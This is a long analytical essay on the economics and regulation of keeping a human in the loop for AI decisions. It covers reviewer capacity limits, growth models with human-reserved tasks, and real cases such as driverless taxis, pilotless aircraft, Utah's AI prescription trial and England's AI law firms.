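Audits of override rates take the least work, because the software already keeps the records. A hospital could ask why one radiologist rejects half of the flagged clots and another almost none. Northwell's specialists also examine who was right, though the result can depend on their method. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reported an earlier analysis of the same 32,501 scans that found the software right in 23% of disagreements, about twice the published figure. *ESR Essentials*,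 a guide for European radiologists, suggests also tracking the time people spend on corrections. If they accept more of the software's output while spending less time on it, the cause may be automation bias, but it may also be better software.

The rate at which officials override a machine should never become a target. Suppose the machine decides 10,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, and officials have to override 5% of its decisions to show that they are checking them. That is 500 overrides, so even if they catch every error, they must also overturn 400 correct decisions.

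A legislature could cap reviewers' caseloads, plant errors to test them, and have specialists examine a sample of the cases where reviewers and the machine disagree. Together, these methods could force substantive review of work that a competent person can still judge, such as a loan file, an insurance claim or a conventional bridge. Employers would resist because they would have to pay for thousands of hours of work that a nominal review avoids, and the decisions might still be no better than the machine's.

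If no human can understand the work, enforcement can't make the required check effective. Even if an inspector made an engineer spend a week on an incomprehensible design, the engineer still couldn't find the fault. In such cases the law could at most require a test of the whole system, as Green proposes, or forbid the design.

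## When a required human limits output

A check that works takes up some of a qualified person's time, and only so many people are qualified. If *S* people may sign, each of them works *T* hours a year, and the review time is *h* hours per decision, the number of decisions in a year can't exceed

*S* × *T* / *h*

Suppose a country has 100,000 licensed signers who each spend 1,600 hours a year on reviews, or 160 million hours in total. The number of designs or claims they can approve depends on how long they must spend on each one.

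| Review time per decision | Most decisions in a year | Labour cost of each, at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 16 million | $1,500 |
| 6 minutes | 1.6 billion | $15 |
| 5 seconds | about 115 billion | about 21 cents |

The wording of the law could be the same in all three rows. Even the five seconds in the last row is realistic, since Cigna's doctors took about a quarter of that time.

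The limit matters only when people want more decisions than it allows. If clients order 10 million designs a year, the signers can spend ten hours on each and have 60 million hours to spare. If AI makes design so cheap that clients order 50 million, ten-hour reviews would leave 34 million designs unsigned. To sign them all, the signers would have to cut each review to 3.2 hours. Even if they cut reviews from ten hours to six minutes, fast growth in orders could bring them back to the limit fairly soon. Orders that started at 16 million a year and doubled every two years would reach 1.6 billion, the most the signers could review at that speed, in about 13 years.

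Delays begin before the signers reach the limit, because work doesn't arrive evenly. Suppose designs arrive at random for one engineer, whose reviews average ten hours but vary a lot. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of *u* / (1 − *u*) times the average review time, where *u* is the share of the engineer's time that reviews fill. A design waits ten hours on average if the engineer is busy half the time, and 90 hours if busy 90% of the time. Engineers who share a queue can shorten the wait, but not if their combined workload exceeds the limit.

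Under a presence requirement *h* stays fixed, so 160 million pilot-hours always cover 80 million hours of flying with two pilots.

### What goes into the price of a signature

A client would probably pay much more than 21 cents even for a five-second review, because the signer is liable for the work. Suppose one design in 10,000 has a hidden fault that does $10 million of harm, and the signer has to pay for it. The expected loss is $1,000 per signature. If the fault is too well hidden for the signer to find, the expected loss is the same whether the review takes five seconds or ten hours. If AI improved until only one design in a million had such a fault, the expected loss would fall to $10.

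Most of this charge would exist without a required human, because faulty designs do harm whoever signs them. If the law made the AI company pay for that harm, the company would add the expected loss to its own price. Requiring a human signer raises the total only if the signer is worse at bearing the risk than the company. A company that sells 100,000 designs a year can expect about ten of these faults and budget for them. A single engineer faces a small chance of ruin, and will either want more than $1,000 to accept it or buy insurance, with a premium that also has to cover the insurer's costs.

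The price of a signature can also include a scarcity premium, but only when clients want more signatures than the signers can supply. Suppose clients would buy 50 million signatures a year at $1,500 each, but the signers can supply only 16 million. The price rises until clients want only 16 million, say at $6,000. The premium is then $4,500 per signature, and clients pay the profession an extra $72 billion a year.

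That $72 billion moves from one group to another, so it doesn't make the country as a whole poorer. The loss comes from the 34 million designs that nobody builds because they are worth signing at $1,500 but not at $6,000. If their values are spread evenly between those two prices, the loss is about $77 billion a year.

High earnings would attract more people to the profession, and the premium would shrink as they qualified. But a US engineer typically needs a four-year degree and about four years of experience, and orders that double every two years would grow sixteenfold in those eight years. If the profession also restricts entry, the premium can last indefinitely. The premium also gives signers a reason to hurry, because at $6,000 a signature, an engineer who cuts the review from ten hours to five doubles their income.

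### If a tenth of all tasks stay human

The effect on a whole economy depends on what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) used a simple model in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* to calculate how much output would rise if AI did most tasks and people did the rest.

A simple example is an economy with ten tasks and ten workers on each. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5, so output is the harmonic mean of the ten inputs, or ten divided by the sum of their reciprocals, which is 10 at first. AI then does nine of the tasks without limit. The reciprocals of those nine inputs fall to zero, so only the last task limits output. Output rises tenfold, to 10 ÷ (1/10) = 100, although the ten people on the last task are working as before. If the other 90 workers join them, output becomes 10 ÷ (1/100) = 1,000, a hundred times its original level.

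The general formula uses *f* for the share of tasks that stay human and *ρ* for a number that depends on the elasticity *σ*, with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*. An elasticity of 0.5 gives *ρ* = −1. If productivity is *A* and each task receives input *I*, output starts at *AI*. When *ρ* is negative, tasks with unlimited input drop out of the calculation. If all the freed inputs crowd into the remaining tasks, each gets *I*/*f*, and output is

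*A*[*f*(*I*/*f*)<sup>*ρ*</sup>]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup> = *AI* × *f*<sup>(1−*ρ*)/*ρ*</sup>

This is Erdil and Besiroglu's result, and it gives the hundredfold rise when *f* is 0.1 and *ρ* is −1. If nobody can move, each remaining task still has only *I*, and output is

*A*[*f* *I*<sup>*ρ*</sup>]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup> = *AI* × *f*<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

which gives the tenfold rise. Jones and Tonetti use an equivalent formula, written in terms of shares of spending, for an economy in which AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. They calculate that unlimited AI for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by only about 18% with an elasticity of 0.3. Neither paper applies the formula to tasks that the law reserves for people, so the tenfold figure is an illustration and not a published estimate.

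The second result is *f* times the first, whatever the elasticity. If humans still do a tenth of tasks, stopping people from moving therefore cuts possible output by nine-tenths.

| Elasticity (*σ*) | Rise in output if nobody can move | Rise if all freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.8-fold | 18-fold |

Economists disagree about which row is realistic. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu thought *ρ* would have to be below about −2 (an elasticity of a third) to block massive increases in output. But if a tenth of tasks are still human, their formula gives a 32-fold rise even at −2, because moving the workers to those tasks is enough to raise output tenfold.

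All these figures assume that AI can supply unlimited input on the tasks it automates. If it supplied only ten times the original input on the nine automated tasks, and no workers moved to the remaining task, output would rise 5.3-fold instead of tenfold. Shortages of energy, land or computer chips could therefore limit output before any legal rule did.

A hundredfold rise is also a change in the level of output, and the growth rate depends on how long the rise takes. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as at least 30% a year. At that rate, output rises tenfold in just under nine years and a hundredfold in about 17 and a half. Over fifty years, the same increases require growth of only 4.7% and 9.6% a year.

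### How licensing slows the move into reserved work

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a payroll clerk who loses a job to AI can help with whatever work people still do. If that work is sealing bridge designs, the licensing requirement, rather than the signing requirement itself, prevents the clerk from starting right away.

In the model, output is proportional to the human input in the remaining tasks, so it rises even if only some workers move into them. With *f* = 0.1 and *ρ* = −1, output rises 20-fold if the licensed workforce doubles, and 50-fold if the workforce grows to five times its size. A workforce that grows by 3% a year takes 23 years to double and 78 years to grow tenfold. At 10% a year, it takes about 7 years to double and 24 years to grow tenfold.

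Some professions could grow faster than others. An airline could train more pilots within a few years if it had the instructors. But Congress sets the number of federal district and appeals judges by statute, so a large supply of qualified lawyers would not increase that number.

Shorter reviews can make up for slow entry. Once everything else is abundant, output depends on how many reviews the signers can complete, *S* × *T* / *h*, so dividing *h* by ten has the same effect as multiplying *S* by ten. In the example, a profession that admits nobody new but cuts its review time from ten hours to one reaches the same hundredfold output as one that admits every freed worker and keeps the ten-hour review. Pilots and train crews can't shorten their work this way, so a barrier to entry matters more for them.

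The size of *f* is hard to estimate. A fifth of US jobs require certification, but *f* would be lower because a signing requirement may reserve only the end of a job for a human. If reviewing and signing took a tenth of the time in those jobs, *f* would be 2%. Even if no workers moved into the reserved work, output could then rise 50-fold with an elasticity of 0.5, but only about fivefold with 0.3.

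Better data on *f* may be possible. Dominski and colleagues split the tasks of nearly 900 occupations into 99,157 smaller ones and had language models judge where people keep an advantage. They count legal or institutional authority as one reason for that advantage, but combine it with physical presence, trust and expert judgment. A score for legal authority alone would be a reasonable first estimate of *f*.

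A law that reserves some tasks for humans therefore limits output, though the limit may be very high. Erdil and Besiroglu call this kind of law an "artificial bottleneck" that could stop AI from fully automating courtrooms or hospitals. They thought regulation was unlikely to block explosive growth, mainly because they expected governments and companies to remove or evade rules that cost them so much.

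### Why the last weak links decide the timing

Jones and Tonetti use the same idea to forecast growth. In their model, the economy uses tasks to produce both goods and new ideas. Ideas improve the machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. This feedback speeds up growth, but the tasks left to people hold it back, because people improve at them slowly. Growth can explode only once machines do all the tasks.

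They ran the model with two sets of numbers. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of American business, where machines have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In the second, AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. The March 2026 draft had these results:

| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy improves like computers |
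|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Almost 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Explosion after 2100 | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

Infinite income is a mathematical result and can't happen in a real economy, but it shows where the model stops restraining growth.

For each calibration, Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which 3% of tasks always require people. Growth then eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which they assume is 0.5% a year. In the slower calibration, this makes no visible difference for about 75 years, because people are still doing many other tasks. In the faster one, it prevents the explosion before 2060. A law that permanently reserved a few per cent of tasks for people would therefore hardly affect growth this century if AI develops slowly, but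 could affect it a great deal within decades if AI develops fast.

These numbers are still changing. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of the two economists' February talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The March draft estimates that American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since 1950 if no further tasks had been automated. Jones's May slides raised growth in the faster case to 13%, and a later draft lowered the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.2.

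The data are also rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in each decade. According to its answers, machines did 33% of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They call this a heroic measurement. If automation was actually half as fast, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The limits on automation in Jones and Tonetti's draft are technical, not legal. Its examples of work likely to stay human for decades include caring for a confused dementia patient at night and rewiring an old building. A legal rule would have the same effect in the equations, since it sets the machine's usable productivity at a task to zero. But a required signature differs from patient care because the human time it takes can fall quickly. If human productivity grows 0.5% a year, people take more than 900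 years to become a hundred times as productive, while a signer can do so by cutting a review from ten hours to six minutes. A rule requiring a human to be present is much closer to what Jones and Tonetti model, because the human time it takes doesn't fall.

### Critics who expect faster growth

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks, although companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. Coey also wants the model to include AI systems that improve AI, and digital workers whose numbers grow with investment.

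These are good objections to a technical limit, but most of them are weaker against a legal one. A billion digital engineers can't seal a drawing if the law requires a person, and more research won't qualify them. Coey also points out that the model has either a person or a machine do each task, whereas they might do the hardest ones together, with the machine making the person more productive. That objection still applies to a legal limit. For example, a program could help an engineer by showing the five riskiest joints in a bridge, and companies facing a legal bottleneck would have a strong reason to build it.

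The blog Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour, and predicts that robots will do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030. After that, limits such as energy would hold back growth. The argument depends on machines being allowed to do all the work they can. If a new power station still needs an engineer's seal, that step remains a human weak link even if robots pour the concrete.

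According to the same post, some work, such as professional sport, may stay human without being needed for rapid expansion. The same distinction is useful for judging legal rules. Engineers' seals affect factories, power lines and data centres, so a shortage of them could slow investment throughout the economy. A shortage of human arbitrators would inconvenience companies with disputes, but would slow the construction of chip factories much less.

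*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model, in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. That outcome is unlikely if the law caps the share of tasks that machines may do, since automation then has to stop at that share.

### Human checking as the scarce input

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that human verification is a bottleneck because it depends on human time and experience, so its cost falls slowly, if at all. Meanwhile, the cost of having AI do a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, which keeps widening the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check.

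This would explain which AI products succeeded first. People can judge a chatbot's answer, a picture or a few lines of code in seconds. A system that runs a company's supply chain for six months might make a thousand decisions whose effects take years to appear, so verifying its work costs far more than producing it. They argue that even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% left to human oversight limits the growth that society can safely get from AI.

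A firm can release AI output without checking it, though not safely. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect many firms to do this because they keep the profit while other people bear much of the risk. Measured output would then grow quickly, but some of it would be worthless or harmful, which they call a hollow economy. If the law requires a substantive human review, the firm can't release unchecked work, and output slows. If the law accepts a nominal review, the firm pays someone to sign and releases nearly as much as before.

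The paper also predicts that *S*, the number of capable checkers, will fall. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing its routine parts, so firms that give those parts to AI train fewer successors. Meanwhile, senior staff turn what they know into training data, which helps AI replace them.

The evidence on junior staff is mixed. Dominski and colleagues found that between 2023 and 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation rise in an occupation's exposure to AI. But the fall was concentrated in office and customer service jobs and among people without a college degree. Technical occupations contributed little, so the findings are not yet evidence of a shortage of future engineers.

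### When a machine can check the machine

One objection is that AI could do the checking too. Catalini, Hui and Wu answer that an AI checker trained in much the same way as the system it checks will tend to miss the same errors, and its approval will give people false confidence. This is a serious problem when one language model grades another's essay, but it doesn't apply to every automatic check.

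Mathematics has the clearest counterexample. In October 2026 Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote the computer-checked version in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The proof checker applies fixed rules of logic to every step and rejects the proof if any step fails, so it catches a false step even if every agent misses it.

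People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because a program can correctly prove the wrong theorem. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. A mathematician might need a day to check the definitions whether the proof is fifty pages long or 15,000, so human review time no longer grows with the amount of work the AI does.

Some signed work could come close to this, such as a bridge design that conventional structural software can test against the building code. The engineer would then check that the loads and soil data describe the real site. A prison sentence is at the other extreme, because nobody can write a complete formal test of whether it is just. Most professional work lies in between, with parts that a fixed program can verify and parts that depend on whether the assumptions fit the facts.

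Machine checking therefore weakens the claim that human verification must be the main limit on growth. If the licensing board counts the machine's check towards the review, the engineer can honestly reduce *h*, though the law still requires a seal for the bridge even after a perfect check.

### The worker who presses the on-switch

A task that only people may do can be essential to the economy and still pay almost nobody. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, imagine an economy in which machines do everything except switch themselves on. Production stops unless someone presses the switch every morning, but a second person would add nothing.

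Wages in a competitive market depend on what one more worker adds, so the pay for this job could fall below what a person needs to live on. Korinek and Juelfs use the term *weak economic redundancy* for this situation, in which labour as a whole is indispensable but there is far more of it than is needed.

A quick signature works in much the same way. If a country needs a billion signatures a year and each takes five seconds, about 870 people signing full-time can provide them. If 100,000 people hold the licence, they will compete for the work and drive down the price. If the profession admits only 870, a charge of $1 per signature would bring each of them about $1.15 million a year. The licence would make those few people rich without creating more work for everyone else.

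Jones gives the more hopeful example of radiologists, who are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them. Jones explains that a radiologist does many tasks that depend on each other, so automating some of them can make the rest more valuable. This holds while the remaining tasks fill much of the working day. A radiologist whose only remaining task was to approve a finished report in five seconds would be closer to the person at the switch.

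Korinek and Juelfs use the term *nostalgic jobs* for work that survives because customers prefer a human, and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. These jobs last only if customers can tell a human from a machine, still want the human, and have enough income to pay for one. Where the law requires a human, somebody still has to pay for one, as taxpayers do for judges.

How many people a human requirement keeps in work depends on the total hours it requires, which is the number of decisions multiplied by *h*. Sixteen million ten-hour reviews fill 100,000 full-time jobs, or about 0.06% of an American labour force of 165 million. Ten professions of that size would employ only 0.6% of it. A law would employ many more people only if it required long reviews of a very large number of decisions, or a person aboard a very large number of machines, and such laws are also the most likely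 to hold back output.

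## Whether the requirements would last

A law that requires many hours of human work for each decision can hold back output, so people have a lot to gain from removing it. Erdil and Besiroglu expect this pressure to succeed, though perhaps only after a delay.

### How better AI makes a requirement more expensive

Suppose a building design costs $27,000 to draft and $3,000 to review and seal. Abolishing the review and seal would save the client 10%. If AI cuts the drafting cost to $300, the total falls to $3,300, and abolishing them would save 91%. If cheaper drafting also leads clients to order ten times as many designs, total spending on reviews rises tenfold. And if the software becomes so good that reviewers introduce more errors than they remove, clients would be paying for reviews that make the designs worse.

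Erdil and Besiroglu apply this reasoning to AI as a whole. AI that could replace most human labour might raise output by several orders of magnitude, which would give governments strong reasons to allow it. AI also becomes cheaper to train as software and chips improve, so enforcing a restriction would take more and more surveillance. Governments that see AI as a matter of national security are also unlikely to keep up joint restrictions for long.

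Their historical example is England during the Industrial Revolution. To protect its lead in manufacturing, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and merchants from exporting machinery. People still smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and helped build a spinning mill in Rhode Island largely from memory. Parliament lifted the ban on skilled workers emigrating in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

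The ban shows that a country can't easily keep a valuable technology to itself. But Parliament was trying to control what people did abroad, and it had no power over a mill in Rhode Island. A human requirement controls what people do at home, which is much easier. A Texas official who issues building permits can enforce one by checking the drawings for a seal, whatever software exists elsewhere.

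Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is a closer precedent. It required every self-propelled road vehicle to have a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament relaxed the rule in 1878 and exempted light vehicles in 1896. The rule lasted 31 years, but for most of that time there were few vehicles to slow down. Parliament dropped it soon after motor cars arrived and wealthy people wanted to drive them, which partly supports Erdil and Besiroglu.

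Cheaper rules can last much longer. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, and Oregon had a similar ban from 1951 to 2023. Any attendant can do the job, so these aren't human requirements in the sense used here. But the bans stayed in force for decades after attendants stopped being technically necessary, while almost all drivers in other states used self-service pumps. An attendant adds only a little to the price of a tank of petrol, and a driver in the middle of New Jersey won't cross a state line to avoid one.

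Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has not stopped proliferation, more than the regulation of nuclear power. They may be right about limits on training AI, but nuclear power seems the better comparison for a rule about who signs a drawing. A power station can't move, and a regulator can close it. Germany shut its last reactors in 2023 while other countries were building new ones.

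### Who would campaign for repeal

Even a very expensive law can survive if nobody organises against it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to lose or gain. Suppose a signing requirement costs 100 million households $30 a year each, and the money goes to 100,000 signers. Each signer would receive $30,000 a year and would fight to keep the rule, while hardly any household would write a letter to save $30.

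AI companies could change this balance, because they are also few and have a lot at stake. If repeal let one company earn even a tenth of that $3 billion, it could afford a large lobbying campaign. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026), a survey of US legislation for the Social Science Research Council, describes intense lobbying against AI regulation of any kind. But a company may prefer a waiver for itself to a general repeal, which would also admit its competitors. A waiver is also easier for a government to grant.

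Customers can sometimes avoid a requirement without campaigning against it. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor who studies licensing, gives the example of a contract for funeral services. Writing one for a client used to require a law licence, but anyone can now ask ChatGPT for it, and it isn't clear whom a bar association should pursue. Allensworth expects this to shrink the range of work that counts as practising law. Customers can avoid lawyers this way because most contracts are binding without a lawyer's signature, but a school district that needs a building permit can't do the same.

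### What can move abroad

A bridge must be approved where it stands. A firm or AI system in another country can do all the drafting, but an engineer with a local licence must still seal the drawings. Flights, trials and medical treatment are also tied to a place. The EU's restriction on automated decisions can cover even a foreign company if it offers loans to people in the EU.

Manufactured goods are different. Most US states exempt engineers who design products for their own employer from licensing, so a car or a pump needs no engineer's seal. If a country required a seal for every product made there, its factories would compete with imports designed entirely by AI. They would lose jobs and sales that the government could count, so the requirement would probably not last long.

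Audits are somewhere in between. A company can hire an auditor almost anywhere, but the country where it sells its shares decides which audits count. A foreign firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the PCAOB and follow its standards. The company could avoid these rules by listing elsewhere, but few would think it worth losing some access to American investors to save a small amount of human review.

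Governments can also come under pressure when no activity moves elsewhere. If one state accepted AI-designed schools without a professional's seal and built them safely at half the price, voters in the next state would ask why theirs cost more. This is the strongest form of Erdil and Besiroglu's argument as it applies to local rules, because only one government has to go first. Repeal could still take a long time, since other governments would want to see several years of results.

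### Letting a company answer for the machine

Governments that have dropped a requirement for a human have usually made a company accountable for the machine. Typically, a regulator approves the system or the company, and the law treats the company as the driver, operator or provider. The company carries insurance to pay victims and must report accidents. The regulator can suspend the company if the system proves unsafe.

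A company that is accountable for its driverless cars still needs people to test the system, monitor the fleet and deal with problems, but one person can cover many trips at once, which a pilot cannot do. Holding the company accountable also gives the regulator more power than it has over individual drivers, because one order can take every car in a fleet off the road.

### Who counts as the driver

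Laws on driverless taxis have gone furthest in dropping the requirement for a human operator. In Texas, the owner of the automated driving system counts as the operator under traffic law, whether or not anyone is in the car. A 2025 law also requires commercial driverless services to have state authorisation, which officials can suspend. Florida treats the system itself as the operator while it is driving. Software can't pay damages, so someone injured there would still claim against a company or an insurer.

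California took longer to work out who should receive a ticket. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo taxi that had made an illegal U-turn, but they couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver. A state law that applies from July 2026 lets officers issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the department that controls its permit.

People still help run these taxis. Waymo told a US senator in early 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They respond to requests from the car for guidance, such as which way to go round a blocked lane, but the software drives the car. An ordinary taxi fleet of that size would need a driver in every car on the road.

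Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company called an *authorised self-driving entity* is responsible for how an approved vehicle drives itself. Some vehicles will still have a *user-in-charge*, who must be fit to drive and must take over when the car signals. That person can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives while the system is on, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Vehicles without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator to oversee their journeys. After an accident, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if the system was at fault.

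Under the UK act, a named individual at the company can still be prosecuted if the company gives the regulator false or misleading safety information. This resembles the certificates that company officers sign, because the person answers for what the company discloses and not for how the car drives. The government plans to bring the whole act into effect in the second half of 2027, with permits for smaller passenger services before then.

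### Drones and pilotless aircraft

Ordinary US rules for small commercial drones require that the pilot or an observer be able to see the aircraft. Companies that deliver parcels over longer distances have needed individual approvals. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule that would allow drones of up to 1,320 pounds to fly beyond sight, and it reopened the proposal for comment in January 2026.

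The proposal would make the company, not an individual pilot, mainly responsible for safety. Nobody would need a pilot's certificate. The company would name an operations supervisor, who is responsible for all its flights, and flight coordinators, who monitor the drones and can intervene. A delivery company with a basic permit could operate up to 100 drones, while a larger one would need a certificate and closer FAA supervision.

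China has applied the same approach to passengers. In October 2023 its aviation regulator certified the design of EHang's EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft that flies without a pilot. In March 2025 it issued the first operating certificates, to an EHang subsidiary in Guangzhou and a related company in Hefei. These were initially for short flights such as sightseeing. Staff on the ground monitor the aircraft and can intervene. Under China's civil code, the operator is liable if an aircraft injures somebody, unless the victim deliberately caused the harm.

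A pilot would take up one of the two seats in an EH216-S, so requiring one on board would roughly halve what the aircraft could earn. On a 300-seat airliner, two pilots cost each passenger very little. This difference helps explain why regulators have allowed pilotless flight in tiny aircraft but kept the two-pilot rule for large ones, though the number of lives at risk matters too.

### Utah's trial of AI prescriptions

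In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. The trial therefore depends partly on the agency continuing to hold back, which could change under a new administration.

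The state can do this because its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 with the power to relax rules for one company at a time. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry. In this case, the head of the state's licensing division signed.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025. The agreement was to last 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. Doctronic, the company that runs the service, may renew existing prescriptions for about 190 listed medicines. It may not handle controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one. The software checks the patient's identity, asks about side effects and other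 medicines, and sends difficult cases to a doctor.

Doctors review fewer cases as the trial proceeds. They check the first 250 renewals before the prescription goes to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, they check a monthly sample of 5–10%. If a check takes two minutes, the average review time per renewal then falls to between 6 and 12 seconds, not counting the difficult cases. Engineering boards have been reluctant to allow this kind of sampling.

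The agreement also protects practitioners from discipline if their only part in a renewal is "being the named prescriber". A prescription can therefore carry the name of someone who never dealt with the patient and whom the state has promised not to punish for relying on the software. This makes the requirement for a human prescriber almost entirely nominal.

*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), by the doctor Azra Bihorac, gives figures from the first nine months. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety concerns. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events, but those are its own figures. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state. A few hundred renewals are also too few to reveal a rare but fatal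 mistake.

Formally, the company is fully responsible for running the system, and patients keep every legal remedy. The company also carries malpractice insurance. But researchers cited by Nonalgorithmic say its terms of service deny a doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. Michelle Mello of Stanford raised the same problem in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Company liability replaces a doctor's responsibility only if patients can enforce it. A state could forbid such terms as a condition of waiving the doctor's duties.

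The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) tried to stop the trial in April with a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The head of the board told ABC News (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026) that he and his colleagues had learned of the programme from the news. The state refused to suspend the trial. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent a day after the letter, officials pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the board had only an advisory role. They also suggested that the members should have discussed their letter in a public meeting.

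Utah has since expanded the programme. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that the state had let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to write first-time prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. By then Utah had four medical AI trials, and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The state went from renewals to new prescriptions in nine months, before it had finished evaluating the renewals.

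### England's AI law firms

England has allowed AI to deliver legal services while still requiring a human to be responsible. In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law to use AI to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The regulator's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* says that named solicitors are responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. The firm must have insurance, the client must approve each step, and the system may not propose case law.

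A lawyer also checks every document that a language model helps to write. Garfield's chief executive, Philip Young, said in *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) that lawyers now rarely change anything, so the human check "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". He has an obvious interest in cutting the cost of checking, and a low rate of changes doesn't prove that the few changes lawyers still make do harm. But if his records showed that they did, the firm would have a good case for checking only a sample of documents. The solicitors would still be answerable, and review time would fall without any change in the law.

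The regulator authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, in February 2026. LawFairy's system applies immigration rules to a client's facts and refers questions of judgment, such as whether a witness is credible, to a human. No other country had authorised such firms by April, according to Thomas. Sönke Lund, a lawyer quoted in the same article, doubted that complaints procedures were ready for cases in which no individual lawyer had exercised any judgment.

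English solicitors have resisted much less than Utah's doctors. Their professional body, the Law Society, called Garfield's authorisation a significant milestone but asked for safeguards, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025). One likely reason is that solicitors had little small-claims work to lose. At £200 an hour, a solicitor's fees would equal a £1,000 debt after five hours, and the winner of a small claim can't usually recover legal fees from the other side.

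| Activity | Legal position | Who answers for it | People still involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis, US | Lawful in many states, under state rules | The company, as operator or permit holder | Remote assistants |
| Self-driving vehicles, UK | Act passed in 2024; full effect planned for late 2027 | The authorised company; the insurer pays victims first | A user-in-charge, or a licensed operator's staff |
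| Drones flown beyond sight, US | Individual approvals; general rule proposed in 2025 | Mainly the company, under the proposal | Operations supervisor and flight coordinators |
| Pilotless passenger aircraft, China | First operating certificates issued in March 2025 | The operator | Ground staff |
| AI prescription renewals, Utah | Temporary waiver; service running in November 2026 | The company, though its terms limit claims | Named prescriber; doctors for reviews and difficult cases |
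| AI law firms, England | Two firms authorised by April 2026 | The firm and its named solicitors | Solicitors, and clients who approve each step |

In all six cases, governments accepted less human work per trip, flight or document, but people still have duties. Those duties have mostly shifted from doing the task to supervising many instances of it. These are cases where reformers at least partly succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often reformers fail.

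### Professions and unions that can say no

Professions often control the boards that interpret their own licences. Allensworth argues that board members know their profession well but know little about the effects of regulation, so they don't see how much it slows new technology. She watched Tennessee's board for alarm installers pursue a programmer who sold face-recognition software to schools and hospitals. The board decided his work was close enough to installing alarms to need a licence. Getting one would have taken months, long enough for his competitors to catch up.

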